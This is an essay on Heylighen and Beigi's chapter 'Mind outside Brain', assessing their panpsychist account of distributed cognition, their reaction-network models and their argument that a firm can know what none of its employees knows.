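# Heylighen and Beigi's "Mind outside Brain": distributed cognition and the objection to a disembodied superintelligence

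## What does the chapter claim, and what dispute does it enter?

Heylighen and Beigi's *Mind outside Brain* (2018) is a book chapter in the philosophy of mind. They argue that mind belongs to networks of processes in general, and that the human brain is just where its most advanced known form is found. They conclude that an organisation, such as a company, can have knowledge that no single employee has. The chapter's subtitle is "a radically non-dualist foundation for distributed cognition". Dualism is the view that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing, and distributed cognition is thinking whose contents and steps are spread over several people, tools and actions.

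Francis Heylighen is a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. His research focuses on how complex and intelligent organisation arises and evolves, according to the university page *Francis Heylighen*. Shima Beigi wrote a doctorate on resilience at the University of Bristol. Bristol's record of *Mind outside Brain* lists the chapter as accepted in 2016, and Oxford University Press published it two years later in *Socially Extended Epistemology*, a collection about knowledge that depends on groups. J. Adam Carter, Andy Clark and colleagues (2018) edited the collection and wrote its *Introduction*. Heylighen and Beigi's main target is a hypothesis that Clark helped to invent.

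### Otto's notebook

Most scientists who study the mind place it inside the head, or at least inside the body. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *The Edge of Thought*, calls this position vehicle internalism, the view that the physical machinery thoughts need is all inside the body. Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers argued against it in *The Extended Mind* (1998), a short article that set off the modern debate. They claimed that a person's mental states can consist partly of things outside the skull.

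Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must fit falling shapes into slots. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape by ninety degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination, but about 300 on the screen with a button, including the time needed to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape fits at all. If players did the same rotation in their heads, everyone would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers reasoned that doing it on a screen is no reason to call it anything else.

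A sceptic could accept this and still insist that beliefs stay in the brain. Clark and Chalmers respond with the case of Otto and Inga. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook he always carries. When he hears of the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They add a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but whose notebook has the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to the wrong street because his belief differs from Otto's, and that difference lies entirely in what is written in their notebooks.

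One could object that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street after looking. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds an unnecessary step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be unnecessary to explain Inga's walk by citing a belief about the contents of her memory.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for something outside the brain to count as part of a person's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, can easily get at its contents, trusts them automatically, and consciously endorsed them when he wrote them down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require that last condition. A guidebook that a tourist opens once does not qualify, but a spouse might, and so might a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes. They also allowed that experiences may depend on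 the brain alone.

### Hutchins's navigators

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins reached a similar view from a different starting point. His encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* sets out two principles for the field. Researchers should draw the boundary of a cognitive system where little information crosses it, wherever that is. They should also expect many kinds of cognitive events, some of them outside any individual's skin. On these principles, thinking can spread across the members of a group, between a person and the surrounding objects, and through time, as when a tool made long ago changes the task of whoever uses it now.

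Hutchins's examples come from ship navigation. Suppose a ship covers 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, and the navigator wants its speed in knots. Algebra would work but is slow, so the navigator uses a nomogram, a card printed with logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. A ruler laid across the two known values crosses the third scale at the answer, about 17. Calculating the speed requires a division and a conversion of units, yet the navigator has only lined up a ruler and read a scale. Hutchins argues that one has to look at the navigator, ruler and card together to find the computation. Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* extends the point to groups, whose cognitive properties depend on how their members are organised and need not match those of any member.

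This claim differs from the one about Otto. Clark and Chalmers ask how far one person's mind extends, whereas Hutchins starts from a working system and asks what it computes. He has described the distributed perspective as a way of looking at the world that makes no claim about the world's nature. The review of *Socially Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rightly separates the two lines of research. Heylighen and Beigi put both under the heading "distributed cognition", along with several neighbouring theories about the role of the body and the situation. This grouping suits a chapter about organisations, but it makes it easy to lose track of whose mind is in question, and much of the discussion below depends on that.

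### Helping to think and being part of thinking

Critics who make the best-known objection to the extended mind accept almost all of the facts above. They agree that Otto needs the notebook, but argue that it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of his thinking. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, put the objection as a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call the mistake of concluding that an object is part of a thinker because the two interact closely the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerve cells, for example, interact very closely with the muscle they drive, but they are not muscle.

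Adams and Aizawa argue that a "mark of the cognitive," rather than close interaction, settles what belongs to a mind. They propose that cognitive processes involve non-derived content. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a tree means what it does without anyone's agreement. They also propose that cognitive processes obey their own causal principles, such as the psychological laws of how memories form and return. Ink in a notebook has only the meaning that writers and readers give it, and it does not behave like memory in a brain. Adams and Aizawa present this as an empirical finding that could turn out false.

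In a related argument, the philosopher Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, disputes the literal claim that cognitive states contain pieces of the environment as parts. A more modest description fits the same behaviour. Wheeler gives the example of a skilled bartender who lines up differently shaped glasses in the order of the drinks requested, so that the order is easy to see and doesn't have to be memorised. Watching the bartender can't settle which description is right, because both fit. On the modest description, which philosophers call embedded cognition, the bartender's memory stays in the head and relies on the glasses, whereas on the extended description the glasses are part of the machinery of memory.

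Rupert thinks scientific practice can decide between the competing views. His *Distributed Cognition and Extended Mind Theory* points out that cognitive models of every school describe an integrated system that persists while objects come and go around it. In human beings, that system normally lies inside the body. Once a theorist has described it, saying that a new mind forms each time the bartender picks up a glass explains nothing more.

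Clark answers the charge of fallacy in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, where he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding. The 1998 article gives him some support. Its argument about Otto depends on the notebook's role, which Clark and Chalmers take to be the role of memory, and not on close interaction alone. A pencil plays no such role, so the joke does not count against the argument.

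But the demand for a mark of the cognitive still stands, because whether two things play the same role depends on how closely one describes it. The notebook and the memory match if both are described loosely, as stored information that guides action, but not if they are described as a psychologist would describe memory, with its particular patterns of learning and forgetting. Clark has suggested that some general account of storing and retrieving information may yet cover both. Adams and Aizawa reply that a possible account is not evidence, and that known devices process information differently from brains, which they say is why phones and computers cannot handle language or recognise faces across varied conditions. Phones and computers now do both, so that part of their case no longer holds, but their broader claim that machines and brains work on different principles could still be true.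 Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, took the steady stream of publications on the matter as a sign that nobody had won.

### What Heylighen and Beigi think went wrong

Heylighen and Beigi attribute the stalemate to philosophers' feeling that beliefs and desires are truly mental, while storing and transmitting information is merely mechanical. Philosophers are therefore reluctant to count a notebook as part of Otto's mind. The common intuition is that Otto simply believes the notebook is a dependable tool. Clark and Chalmers had answered that reading twenty years earlier, but the chapter omits their answer. It traces the feeling back to seventeenth-century physics.

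Heylighen and Beigi describe a mechanistic picture in which the world consists of pieces of matter that push one another along fixed paths, like gears in a clock. The French mathematician Laplace later argued that a demon that knew the position and velocity of every particle in such a world could predict everything that would ever happen. Nothing in this world chooses, but Descartes thought it obvious that the mind chooses freely. In their account, he concluded that the mind cannot obey mechanical laws and, since all matter obeys them, cannot be material. They call the picture "Newtonian" for short, although they know Descartes wrote before Newton.

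Heylighen and Beigi raise two questions about Descartes's solution. How can an immaterial mind feel anything that happens to matter, and how can it move a body whose every motion is already fixed by the laws of mechanics? Few scholars now accept an immaterial soul, and most say that the mind depends on the matter of the brain. But the chapter argues that, in practice, they still treat the mind as a separate agent, now made of brain tissue, that sits inside the skull and looks out. It calls this "Cartesian materialism", a term the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined for the narrower idea that there is one place in the brain where experience all comes together. Chalmers's "hard problem of consciousness", the problem of why physical processing should come with any feeling at all, helps to sustain this separation. Chalmers argues that a machine that behaved exactly like a person might still feel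 nothing.

Heylighen and Beigi propose giving up the view of matter as inert particles, which they blame for the gap between mind and matter. They say that physics and biology now describe unpredictable processes instead, and that a philosophy that takes reactions as its basic elements would have no such gap.

This diagnosis may help explain why people find the hard problem hard, but it is much weaker as an explanation of why philosophers reject the extended mind. Adams and Aizawa appeal to meaning and psychological laws, not to free will or feeling, and they could accept all of modern physics and still deny that ink on paper can remember. Rupert comes closer to the diagnosis when he reports the view that a mind is the locus of control of intelligent behaviour, which does sound like an agent inside the skull. But the argument rests on which system persists and stays integrated, and it does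 not require a mechanistic view of the world.

### A "misguided" hypothesis

Heylighen and Beigi call Clark and Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis "misguided", although they also believe that minds exist outside brains. They object to its assumption that mind originates in the brain and then reaches out a little, as an arm reaches further with a stick. In their view, mind is a property of all minimally active matter, so it does not have to extend out from the brain. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that all matter has some rudimentary form of mind.

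The charge is only partly fair. Clark and Chalmers wrote that extended cognition is "a core cognitive process, not an add-on extra". They compared human thought to a fish's swimming, which is efficient because the fish exploits eddies in the water, and suggested that brains evolve and develop around language in much the same way. But they do use the brain as the standard for Otto's notebook, which counts as part of his mind only because it does what a brain would otherwise do, and stops counting if he stops consulting it.

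Others had already objected to the word "extended". Hutto and colleagues proposed calling minds "extensive" because they involve the world from the start. They cite the philosopher John Sutton, who preferred "distributed" because "extended" suggests an inner core that spreads later. But Hutto and colleagues had quite different reasons from Heylighen and Beigi, and these did not require a particle to have a mind. They argued that basic thinking does not represent the world at all, and so has no inner representations to keep in the head.

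If all active matter has a trace of mind, as panpsychism holds, then a pencil with a trace of mind is not absurd, and Adams and Aizawa's joke fails. Panpsychism also answers their demand for a mark of the cognitive, though it sets the mark so low that nearly everything passes. But the dispute is about whether the notebook is part of *Otto's* mind, and on this point Heylighen and Beigi have changed the question to whether the notebook has a mind of its own. If it has some faint mentality, so, presumably, do Otto's shoes and the pavement on 53rd Street. Something must still distinguish the things that belong to Otto's thinking from the things that merely help it along or lie nearby, and the claim that mind is everywhere cannot do that, because it applies to everything equally.

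The new question may suit Heylighen and Beigi better, because they want to know what an organisation knows, and an organisation need not be an extension of anybody. Rupert's test, which counts against Otto's notebook, could even help them here. It requires an integrated system that persists, and Rupert concedes that it counts against extended minds only to the extent that this system lies within the human body. A firm that outlasts its employees and coordinates their work is at least a candidate. Whether it passes depends on what holds it together, so Heylighen and Beigi need an account of how parts combine into a single agent, which panpsychism alone does not supply.

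### The missing superintelligence

Readers interested in artificial intelligence may come to the chapter for its bearing on superintelligence, which is intelligence far beyond the human level. Chalmers uses "singularity" for a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of AI designs a better one, while Heylighen uses it for a transition past which nobody can extrapolate existing trends. Heylighen expects a "global brain", the joint intelligence of all the people and machines connected by the internet. He has argued against the prospect of a superintelligence that arises in isolation, as a "brain in a vat".

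The objection to a disembodied superintelligence comes from a reply to Chalmers that Heylighen published in 2012, not from *Mind outside Brain*. The 2018 chapter does not discuss superintelligence, and its reference list omits the reply, though it includes other work by Heylighen from 2012. Both pieces argue against Chalmers, but anyone who wants to use the chapter to argue against a disembodied superintelligence has to show which premises the two share.

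## How does the chapter build minds out of simple reactions?

Heylighen and Beigi take reactions, not things, as the basic elements of the world, a view they call an action ontology. A reaction, written X → Y, is any process that leads from a condition X to a later condition Y. Examples include methane burning and a person greeting a friend on seeing them. A plus sign joins conditions that hold at the same time, as in chemistry. The outcome need not be certain. If a list of reactions contains both X → Y and X → Z, either Y or Z may follow X.

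### An agent is a list of rules

Some reactions need something that they leave unchanged, which chemists call a catalyst and Heylighen and Beigi call an agent. They write such a reaction as A + X → A + Y, where A is the agent. When a dog eats meat, the dog is the agent because the meat changes and the dog is still there afterwards. The definition is broad enough to include a hard floor that breaks a falling glass.

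Most agents take part in many reactions, so one can describe an agent by listing its rules. The example that Heylighen and Beigi work through is an agent A with seven of them:

X → Y, Y → Z, U → Z, V → W, W → G, E → F, F → G

A system that starts at X goes to Y, then to Z, and stops, because no rule leads out of Z. From V it goes through W to G, and from E through F to G, where it also stops. Z and G are attractors, states that a system moves into and does not leave by itself. The states that lead to an attractor form its basin. If something knocks the system from G back to F, the next step returns it to G. If something diverts it from E to W instead of F, it still reaches G. It looks as if A were stepping in to make sure the system gets there.

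Heylighen and Beigi use this diagram to define mental terms. A "sensation" is a condition that the agent reacts to, and it also counts as a rudimentary belief that the condition holds. A "desire" is an attractor, such as G. An "intention" is the path the agent would follow if nothing disturbed it, such as E → F → G.

The words fit less well when the disturbance is larger. If the system is pushed from F to Y, it will go to Z and stay there. A's rules don't rank G above Z or Z above G, so they give no basis for saying which one A wanted. By contrast, if someone pushed Otto into a side street on his way to the museum, he would turn round and head for the museum again. Heylighen and Beigi limit their claim to disturbances within a basin, and within that limit it is true. But a desire in this sense does not survive a change of circumstances the way ordinary desires usually do.

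### What does a rolling ball want?

Heylighen and Beigi justify the vocabulary with Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If John wants to see a football match and believes that the bus is the best way to get there, one can predict that he will take the bus. The alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting what happens next from causes. Heylighen and Beigi argue that one can always translate between the two, because physicists can write causal laws as optimisation principles. A stone falls because gravity pulls it, but one can also describe it as moving so as to lower its potential energy. A stone of mass m at height h has potential energy U = mgh, where g is the strength of gravity, and the force on it is F = −dU/dh = −mg. The minus sign means that the force points towards lower energy. Since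 a rational agent also tries to optimise something, Heylighen and Beigi conclude that one may describe the stone as an agent that wants to be as low as possible.

The formula is right, but it does not show that the stone has a goal. The same force acts on a pendulum, which without friction would keep swinging past its lowest point for ever. And if the two descriptions are equivalent, no observation of a stone could favour the one that attributes a desire to it.

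Heylighen and Beigi have a better case when motion is too complex to calculate. Nobody can compute every bounce of a ball rolling down a hill covered in weeds, stones, gullies and trees, but we can get a good idea of where it will end up by supposing that it wants to be at the bottom, senses the slope, and intends to take the steepest way down. But this prediction works because it uses a fact about slopes and energy, which a physicist can use without mentioning wants. The prediction fails where a desire would make a difference. A ball that rolls into a deep gully halfway down stays there, whereas a hiker who wanted to reach the bottom would climb out.

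Philosophers have long known of this difficulty. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from any side and after any small push. The marble fits the attractor account of a goal-directed system, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau contrasts it with the kidneys and muscles that keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent. Requiring at least two independent forces to restore the goal state, as in the body, does not remove the difficulty, because a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet also meets that condition. Bedau also quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's admission that if all such systems had goals, nearly every process would have one and the concept would be superfluous.

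Heylighen has since moved towards his critics' view. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, use a leaf blown about by the wind as an example of mere external cause and effect. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". A system such as a living body can stay in that state only while energy flows through it. A stone lying on the floor is at equilibrium, so on this definition it has no goal.

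### Does a useful description make a mind?

Heylighen and Beigi could reply that much of this misses the point. They write that they care less about whether stones actually have mental properties than about how far treating them that way helps people understand and predict the world. That is a reasonable position, but they also conclude that all matter has mind-like properties, which is a claim about matter itself rather than about a convenient way to describe it.

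Heylighen and Beigi quote Dennett's view that there is nothing more to having a belief than being a system that others can reliably predict by treating it as a believer. If he is right, the usefulness of treating something as a believer is enough evidence that it is one. But they admit that the physical stance is adequate for a typical atom, and that the intentional stance is worth applying only if it gives simpler predictions or explanations. By that rule, a typical atom has no mind. They extend the intentional stance to everything because no formal criterion marks off the cases where it is appropriate, but this doesn't show that it is appropriate everywhere, just as the lack of a formal criterion for baldness doesn't show that all men are bald.

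There is a further gap between belief and experience. Chalmers has proposed panpsychism as a possible solution to the hard problem. If the simplest particles already had some rudimentary experience, there would be no need for a separate category of mind. Heylighen and Beigi say their account gives particles such experience, because a particle that senses its surroundings thereby experiences them, much as a stone "feels" gravity. The stone does respond to gravity, but panpsychists and their opponents disagree about whether the response involves any feeling, and calling it an experience doesn't settle that.

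The philosopher William Seager has argued that if matter has mental properties, they should show up in some way that its mechanical properties do not. Heylighen and Beigi answer with radioactivity. Physics doesn't determine when a particular atom decays, so one could see the atom as "deciding" when to do it. This answer is weak, because an event isn't a choice just because nothing determines it. They concede later in the chapter that weighing up alternatives matches our idea of free will much better than quantum chance does.

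### How do tiny minds combine?

Even if every particle has a trace of mind, we still need to explain how many tiny minds make one large mind in a brain but not in a stone, which may contain at least as many particles. Philosophers call this the combination problem.

Heylighen and Beigi argue that whether simple parts form a mind depends on how they are organised. Agents that coordinate their actions can together do things that none of them can do alone. The chapter's test for coordination comes from Chemical Organization Theory, a mathematical method for finding which sets of components in a reaction network can last, which Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio set out in *Chemical organization theory*. A set is closed if the reactions among its members produce no new kinds of component. It is self-maintaining if those reactions can replace everything they use up. A set with both properties is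 an organization, spelled with a z only in this sense. The simplest example is a cycle: X → Y, Y → Z, Z → X.

Heylighen and Beigi also give a larger example, a six-reaction model of the Earth's ecosystem. The last two columns of the table below are not in the chapter.

| What happens | Reaction as printed | Correction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants grow | plants + CO₂ + minerals → plants + O₂ | 2 plants on the right | 2 |
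| Animals eat plants | plants + animals + O₂ → animals + CO₂ + waste | 2 animals on the right | 1 |
| Plants die | plants → waste | none | 1 |
| Animals die | animals → waste | none | 1 |
| Bacteria die | bacteria → waste | none | 2 |
| Bacteria grow on waste | waste + bacteria → bacteria + minerals + CO₂ | 2 bacteria on the right | 2 |

The network is closed, since all seven components on the right side of the reactions also appear on the left. Heylighen and Beigi say that it is also self-maintaining, and that none of the components will ever disappear. That is wrong for the reactions as printed. The growth reaction takes in one plant and produces one, so the number of plants never rises, while animals eat some and others die. The same is true of animals and bacteria. All three die out, leaving waste, minerals and gas.

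Veloz and Bassi (2026), in *Synergy and Complementarity*, give the current form of the strict test. A set passes if all the reactions it makes possible can run at rates above zero without a net loss of any component. In symbols, the condition is Sv ≥ 0, where v is the list of rates and S records how much of each component each reaction adds or removes. Because every rate must be positive, one cannot avoid a net loss of plants by assuming that none of them die. Veloz and Bassi also define a weaker test, which requires only that everything consumed also appear among the products. The ecosystem as printed passes only the weaker test.

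Heylighen and Beigi describe the plants and bacteria as growing, so they presumably meant to have more of them on the right-hand side. Putting a 2 before the plants, animals and bacteria there fixes the network. If the reactions run at the rates in the table, plants then gain two, lose one to the animals and lose one to death. Animals gain one and lose one, bacteria gain two and lose two, and the bacteria return the two units of minerals that the plants use. Oxygen and carbon dioxide each rise by one, and waste rises by three. Nothing has a net loss, so the corrected network is an organization.

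The growing heap of waste is a problem for another step in the argument. Heylighen and Beigi say that an organization is an attractor, and infer that its implicit goal is its own survival. But Veloz and Bassi point out that an organization need not contain an attractor. The components present at a fixed point always form an organization, but the reverse does not hold. The corrected ecosystem has no fixed point with all its reactions running, because eating and dying add waste, and bacteria only turn waste into more bacteria, so the total of waste and bacteria always rises. Heylighen and Beigi may mean only that the kinds of component stop changing, which would be a weaker sort of goal.

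The chapter's account explains how small agents can make up a larger one. If having a mind means no more than sensing conditions and heading for attractors, it also explains how small minds make up a larger one. But it does not explain how many small experiences could become one experience, which is the part of the combination problem that worries Chalmers and Seager. It also finds minds in too many sets of parts. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio analyse a network of four kinds of molecule and find six organizations in it. One is the empty set, and the other five overlap, since they all contain the same kind of molecule. If each of these five is an agent with a mind of its own, the network has five minds. A brain would contain far more, and the account would need some other way to identify the one that is the person.

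### Memory, deliberation and zombies

A stone or a particle is what Heylighen and Beigi call a reactive agent, in which an incoming signal turns directly into an outgoing effect. In a complex agent, such as an organization, the signal first changes the agent's internal state, and what the agent does next depends on that state. Suppose a network starts in state S and has the rules S + X → T and T + X → T + Y. The first time it meets X, it moves to state T, with no effect visible from outside. The second time, it produces Y because it has kept a trace of the first encounter, which Heylighen and Beigi call memory. They call the processing between signal and action "deliberation", and note that it may not lead to any action.

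Even a turnstile has this kind of memory, since it unlocks after a coin and then lets one person through. In Heylighen and Beigi's account, it differs from an animal because it doesn't rebuild itself, so it has no survival of its own that memory could help with.

Heylighen and Beigi use the same idea against Chalmers's zombie, an unfeeling machine. They think Chalmers makes the hard problem look hard by assuming that experience has no function. They argue that experience results from combining new sensations with memories and judging what they mean for the agent, and that it prepares the agent for actions it may or may not take. They describe a zombie as a mechanism in which stimuli lead directly to actions, with no room for this process.

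But a creature like that could not pass for a person. People remember, hesitate and change their minds, so a zombie that behaved just like a person would need internal states and a good deal of processing between stimulus and action. Chalmers can accept all of this and still ask whether the zombie feels anything. Heylighen and Beigi plausibly explain what deliberation is for, but they do not show that it must come with feeling.

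### What meditation can show

Heylighen and Beigi do not expect their argument to feel convincing, because most people have a strong sense of a self that sits behind the eyes and looks out. They argue that this sense is largely learned. Infants do not yet distinguish themselves from the world, and intense meditation can bring on an "oceanic feeling" in which people seem to merge with something larger. The chapter's abstract lists such experiences as support for the theory, along with mathematical models.

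If a person who is awake and aware can lose the feeling of being a separate self, then that feeling is not a necessary part of experience, and it is not proof that the mind is a separate thing inside the skull. But a feeling of merging with the world is not evidence that the world has a mind. One would expect this feeling if the brain normally marks a boundary between self and surroundings and meditation disrupts that process.

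People can also draw opposite lessons from such experiences. The chapter takes meditation as evidence that mind and world are inseparable. In *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness* (2025), a later paper by Heylighen and Beigi, Beigi describes a seven-day retreat in the dark and draws the lesson that awareness "stands alone, requiring no external support".

### A later theory with fewer conscious minds

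That paper is part of a theory of consciousness that the two have developed since 2023. Heylighen (2023) first sketched it in *Our local field theory of consciousness*, where he reported "a real breakthrough" on the hard problem. They now call it local prospect theory. A prospect is the range of things an agent can see itself doing or thinking next, and they hold that consciousness needs such a range. For example, someone who deliberately pushes a vase off its stand in a museum has considered leaving it alone, but someone whose arm jerks into the vase after a wasp sting has not considered any options, so the movement is unconscious.

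*Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness* measures the width of a prospect by its entropy, H = −Σ P log P, where P is the probability of each possible development. If only one development is possible, H is zero and the activity is wholly unconscious. Heylighen and Beigi then define breadth as B = H(A|C) / (H(A) − H(A|C)), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the agent's actions and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the conditions the agent faces. Suppose an agent meets two conditions equally often and has a different habitual response to each. If it always follows habit, H(A|C) and B are both zero. If it gives the other response one time in four, H(A) is 1 bit, H(A|C) is about 0.81 bits, and B is about 4.3. Heylighen and Beigi accept that nobody can yet calculate these figures for a real person, and suggest substitutes, such as asking people to write down everything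 they might do at that moment.

Unpredictability alone cannot determine how conscious a system is, or a tossed coin would be highly conscious. Heylighen and Beigi exclude random noise in a wasp's nervous system because it gives the wasp nothing to consider consciously. This is sensible, but it means that entropy measures consciousness only in a system already known to be conscious. It also rules out the chapter's suggestion about radioactive atoms, because their decay is random noise too.

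The later theory is much narrower about consciousness than the chapter. In 2018 Heylighen and Beigi attributed "experience" and "free will" to every agent, at least in quotation marks. In the later theory, a wasp that reacts automatically "lacks any form of consciousness", and so does a complex circuit of transistors if it has no goals. The evidence about wasps is thin. Heylighen once saw one keep crawling for several minutes after a glass had cut it in two. In the 2023 sketch he went further, writing that an organism with only one possible reaction to each condition can sense things but behaves like an automaton, or perhaps a zombie. That description fits Agent A, from which the chapter derived sensation, desire and intention, because Agent A has exactly one rule for each condition.

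The 2025 paper describes consciousness as activity that circulates in the brain and may extend outside it, as when blind people seem to feel the ground at the tip of a cane. This new theory returns to the picture of a mind that starts in the brain and reaches out, which Heylighen and Beigi had objected to in the extended mind hypothesis.

They still use condition–action rules and goals as attractors in the later papers, so one can read the two theories together. On that reading, sensing and goal-seeking are widespread, but only some complex agents are conscious. This is more believable than the chapter's panpsychism, and it barely weakens the chapter's argument about companies, because a company could know how to build a car without feeling anything.

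## How can an organisation know what none of its members knows?

Heylighen and Beigi begin their argument about companies with Hutchins's work on teams, which they summarise as the "propagation of state". One sailor's state, such as having just read a compass bearing, determines what that sailor says, which changes the next sailor's state. A state is one of several possibilities, so it carries information, and a team that passes states along is processing information.

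Heylighen and Beigi think this model is adequate if thinking is only complex information processing, but it leaves out what the people on the team want. "The plans are ready" is the same information for everyone who hears it, but it matters to a builder who needs work and not to a passer-by. They therefore replace "state" with "challenge", a situation that prompts an agent to act because acting would leave it better off than not acting. A challenge can be an opportunity, such as a tasty treat, or a danger, such as a poisonous snake.

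Many challenges are too big for one agent. An architect can draw the plan for a house but needs others to build it. The finished plan is a new challenge, which the contractor, builders, carpenter and plumber take up in turn until the house is standing. Heylighen calls this challenge propagation. In *Challenge propagation* (2014), he follows the problem as it moves through a group rather than any one problem-solver. In companies, a challenge usually moves along a planned route, or workflow, and some of the agents are computer programs, measuring instruments or rulebooks.

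Considering what agents want helps explain why a chain can fail even when the information gets through. A builder who has the plan but expects no pay will not build. But the definition requires only that each agent gain by acting, so a chain can meet it without benefiting the company.

### Logarithms, cars and a phone call

An employee who needs a logarithm types the number into a calculator. Before calculators, employees looked logarithms up in books of tables. Nobody in the organisation has memorised more than a few logarithms, but Heylighen and Beigi say that the organisation as a whole knows how to calculate them. They make the same point about manuals and regulations that are too long to remember.

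This is the same case as Otto's notebook, and it shows little about organisations. A surveyor who works alone with a book of tables is in the same position as a company that owns one. Anyone who thinks that Otto merely uses his notebook can say the same of the employees and their tables.

No one person can carry out every operation needed to build a car, but the employees of a car factory can build one together. Each can start only when the earlier steps are complete, so gathering them in a big room isn't enough. If A turns X into Y and B turns Y into Z, B has to know when A has finished. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that knowing how to build a car includes the order of work as well as the skills in the workers' heads.

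No single employee knows how to build the whole car. But Heylighen and Beigi also claim that the factory knows more than all its employees combined, and the example doesn't show that. A production manager may know the order of work, in which case that knowledge is in somebody's brain. The stronger claim needs a case in which nobody knows how the employees' separate pieces of knowledge fit together.

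Their last example is closer to such a case. A client phones John with request U. John recognises it as a case of V but knows nothing else about V, so he passes it to Ann. She knows that V involves W and that Barbara is the expert on W. Barbara sees that W leads to X, which Tom's department handles. Tom recommends action Y, and Jane carries it out. The chapter gives only the letters, so the right-hand column below adds an invented order for a pump.

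| Who | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| John | U → V | This order from Norway is an export order |
| Ann | V → W | Export orders need a customs declaration |
| Barbara | W → X | The declaration needs a safety certificate |
| Tom | X → Y | To get a certificate, send the pump to a laboratory |

The four rules together lead from U to Y, so the firm deals with the order correctly. Yet no employee knows that the Norwegian order calls for a safety certificate (that U leads to X). John has never heard of the certificate, and Barbara knows about declarations but not about this order. Heylighen and Beigi describe one person's reasoning in the same way. Someone who sees a snake thinks that it may be poisonous, that poison can kill, and that it is best to flee, but an observer sees only the person running away.

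The example works only if each colleague passes on nothing but the result. If Ann tells Barbara about the Norwegian order as well as the declaration, Barbara can work out that this order needs a certificate, so one employee knows that U leads to X. People who forward a whole email do this. The example is more realistic for a large bureaucracy where each office sees only its own form.

Now suppose Barbara is working in a different office and Ann can't reach her. The firm can't answer the client, even though every employee still knows everything they knew before. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the network of connections is an essential part of the firm's knowledge.

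### Part of the knowledge, or a condition for using it?

That conclusion doesn't follow from Barbara's absence alone. A power cut could also stop the firm from answering, but electricity isn't part of what the firm knows. Someone who takes an hour to recall a name knew it all along, and one could likewise say that the firm knew what to do but couldn't use its knowledge for an afternoon. Adams and Aizawa raised the same kind of objection to Otto's notebook.

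Heylighen and Beigi's better argument, at the end of the chapter, is that the same people might fail to solve the problem if they were linked differently. A power cut can only stop the firm from answering, but different links can change the answer. If Ann took customs questions to the accounts department, the firm might pay a duty and ship the pump without a certificate. For the same reason, the order of the instructions in a computer program is part of the program, while the power supply is not. By this test, who passes what to whom is part of the firm's know-how, while Barbara's telephone is only needed to use it.

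But much of this pattern is in the employees' heads. Ann knows that Barbara is the expert, and John believes that Ann knows more than he does. A complete list of what the employees know would include these facts and the four rules. It would leave out only the conclusion that U leads to X, much as a list of axioms leaves out the theorems that follow from them.

The firm may know this conclusion, or it may only be able to find it out. Philosophers disagree about a similar case. Alexander Bird imagines a Dr N. who publishes a discovery and dies, after which everyone who read the paper forgets it. Bird argues that the scientific community still knows the discovery, because anyone who needs it can look it up. Jennifer Lackey replies that the community is only in a position to know it.

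Lackey's description fits the pump order better. People who work something out usually remember it and can use it for other purposes. But if nobody keeps a record, this firm must go through the whole chain again for its next Norwegian customer, and it can't use the conclusion to decide which pumps to have tested in advance. By contrast, a factory that produces cars every day knows how to build cars in any ordinary sense. Heylighen and Beigi's argument therefore works better for knowing how to do something than for knowing that something is true.

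### Does the firm need a mind?

None of this requires panpsychism. Heylighen and Beigi say that if Barbara's telephone is broken, it can't "sense" Ann's call, but the example works just as well if we say the phone doesn't ring. The example depends on the rules fitting together and the challenge reaching the right people. Other philosophers defend group knowledge without attributing minds to telephones. Bird compares the role of knowledge in a community with its role in a person. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, S. Orestis Palermos and Deborah Tollefsen extend the idea of know-how to orchestras, sports teams and dance troupes in the same collection as *Mind outside Brain*.

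Panpsychism also can't determine whose knowledge it is. Suppose Barbara works for an outside consultancy. The chain runs as before, but it is no longer clear whether the knowledge belongs to the firm alone or to the firm and the consultancy jointly. Heylighen and Beigi would look for a network that replaces its own essential components, but they admit that this leaves "quite some leeway" in deciding which components are essential. An observer could therefore draw the line around the firm, its suppliers or the whole industry.

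Heylighen and Beigi also need a reason to call the firm's rules knowledge. They say that if an action brings an agent closer to what it wants, the beliefs behind the action are justified and one can assume they are true. They link this to virtue reliabilism, the theory that knowledge comes from a reliable ability. But false beliefs can also lead to success. Villagers who keep away from a swamp because they think spirits live there will also avoid malaria.

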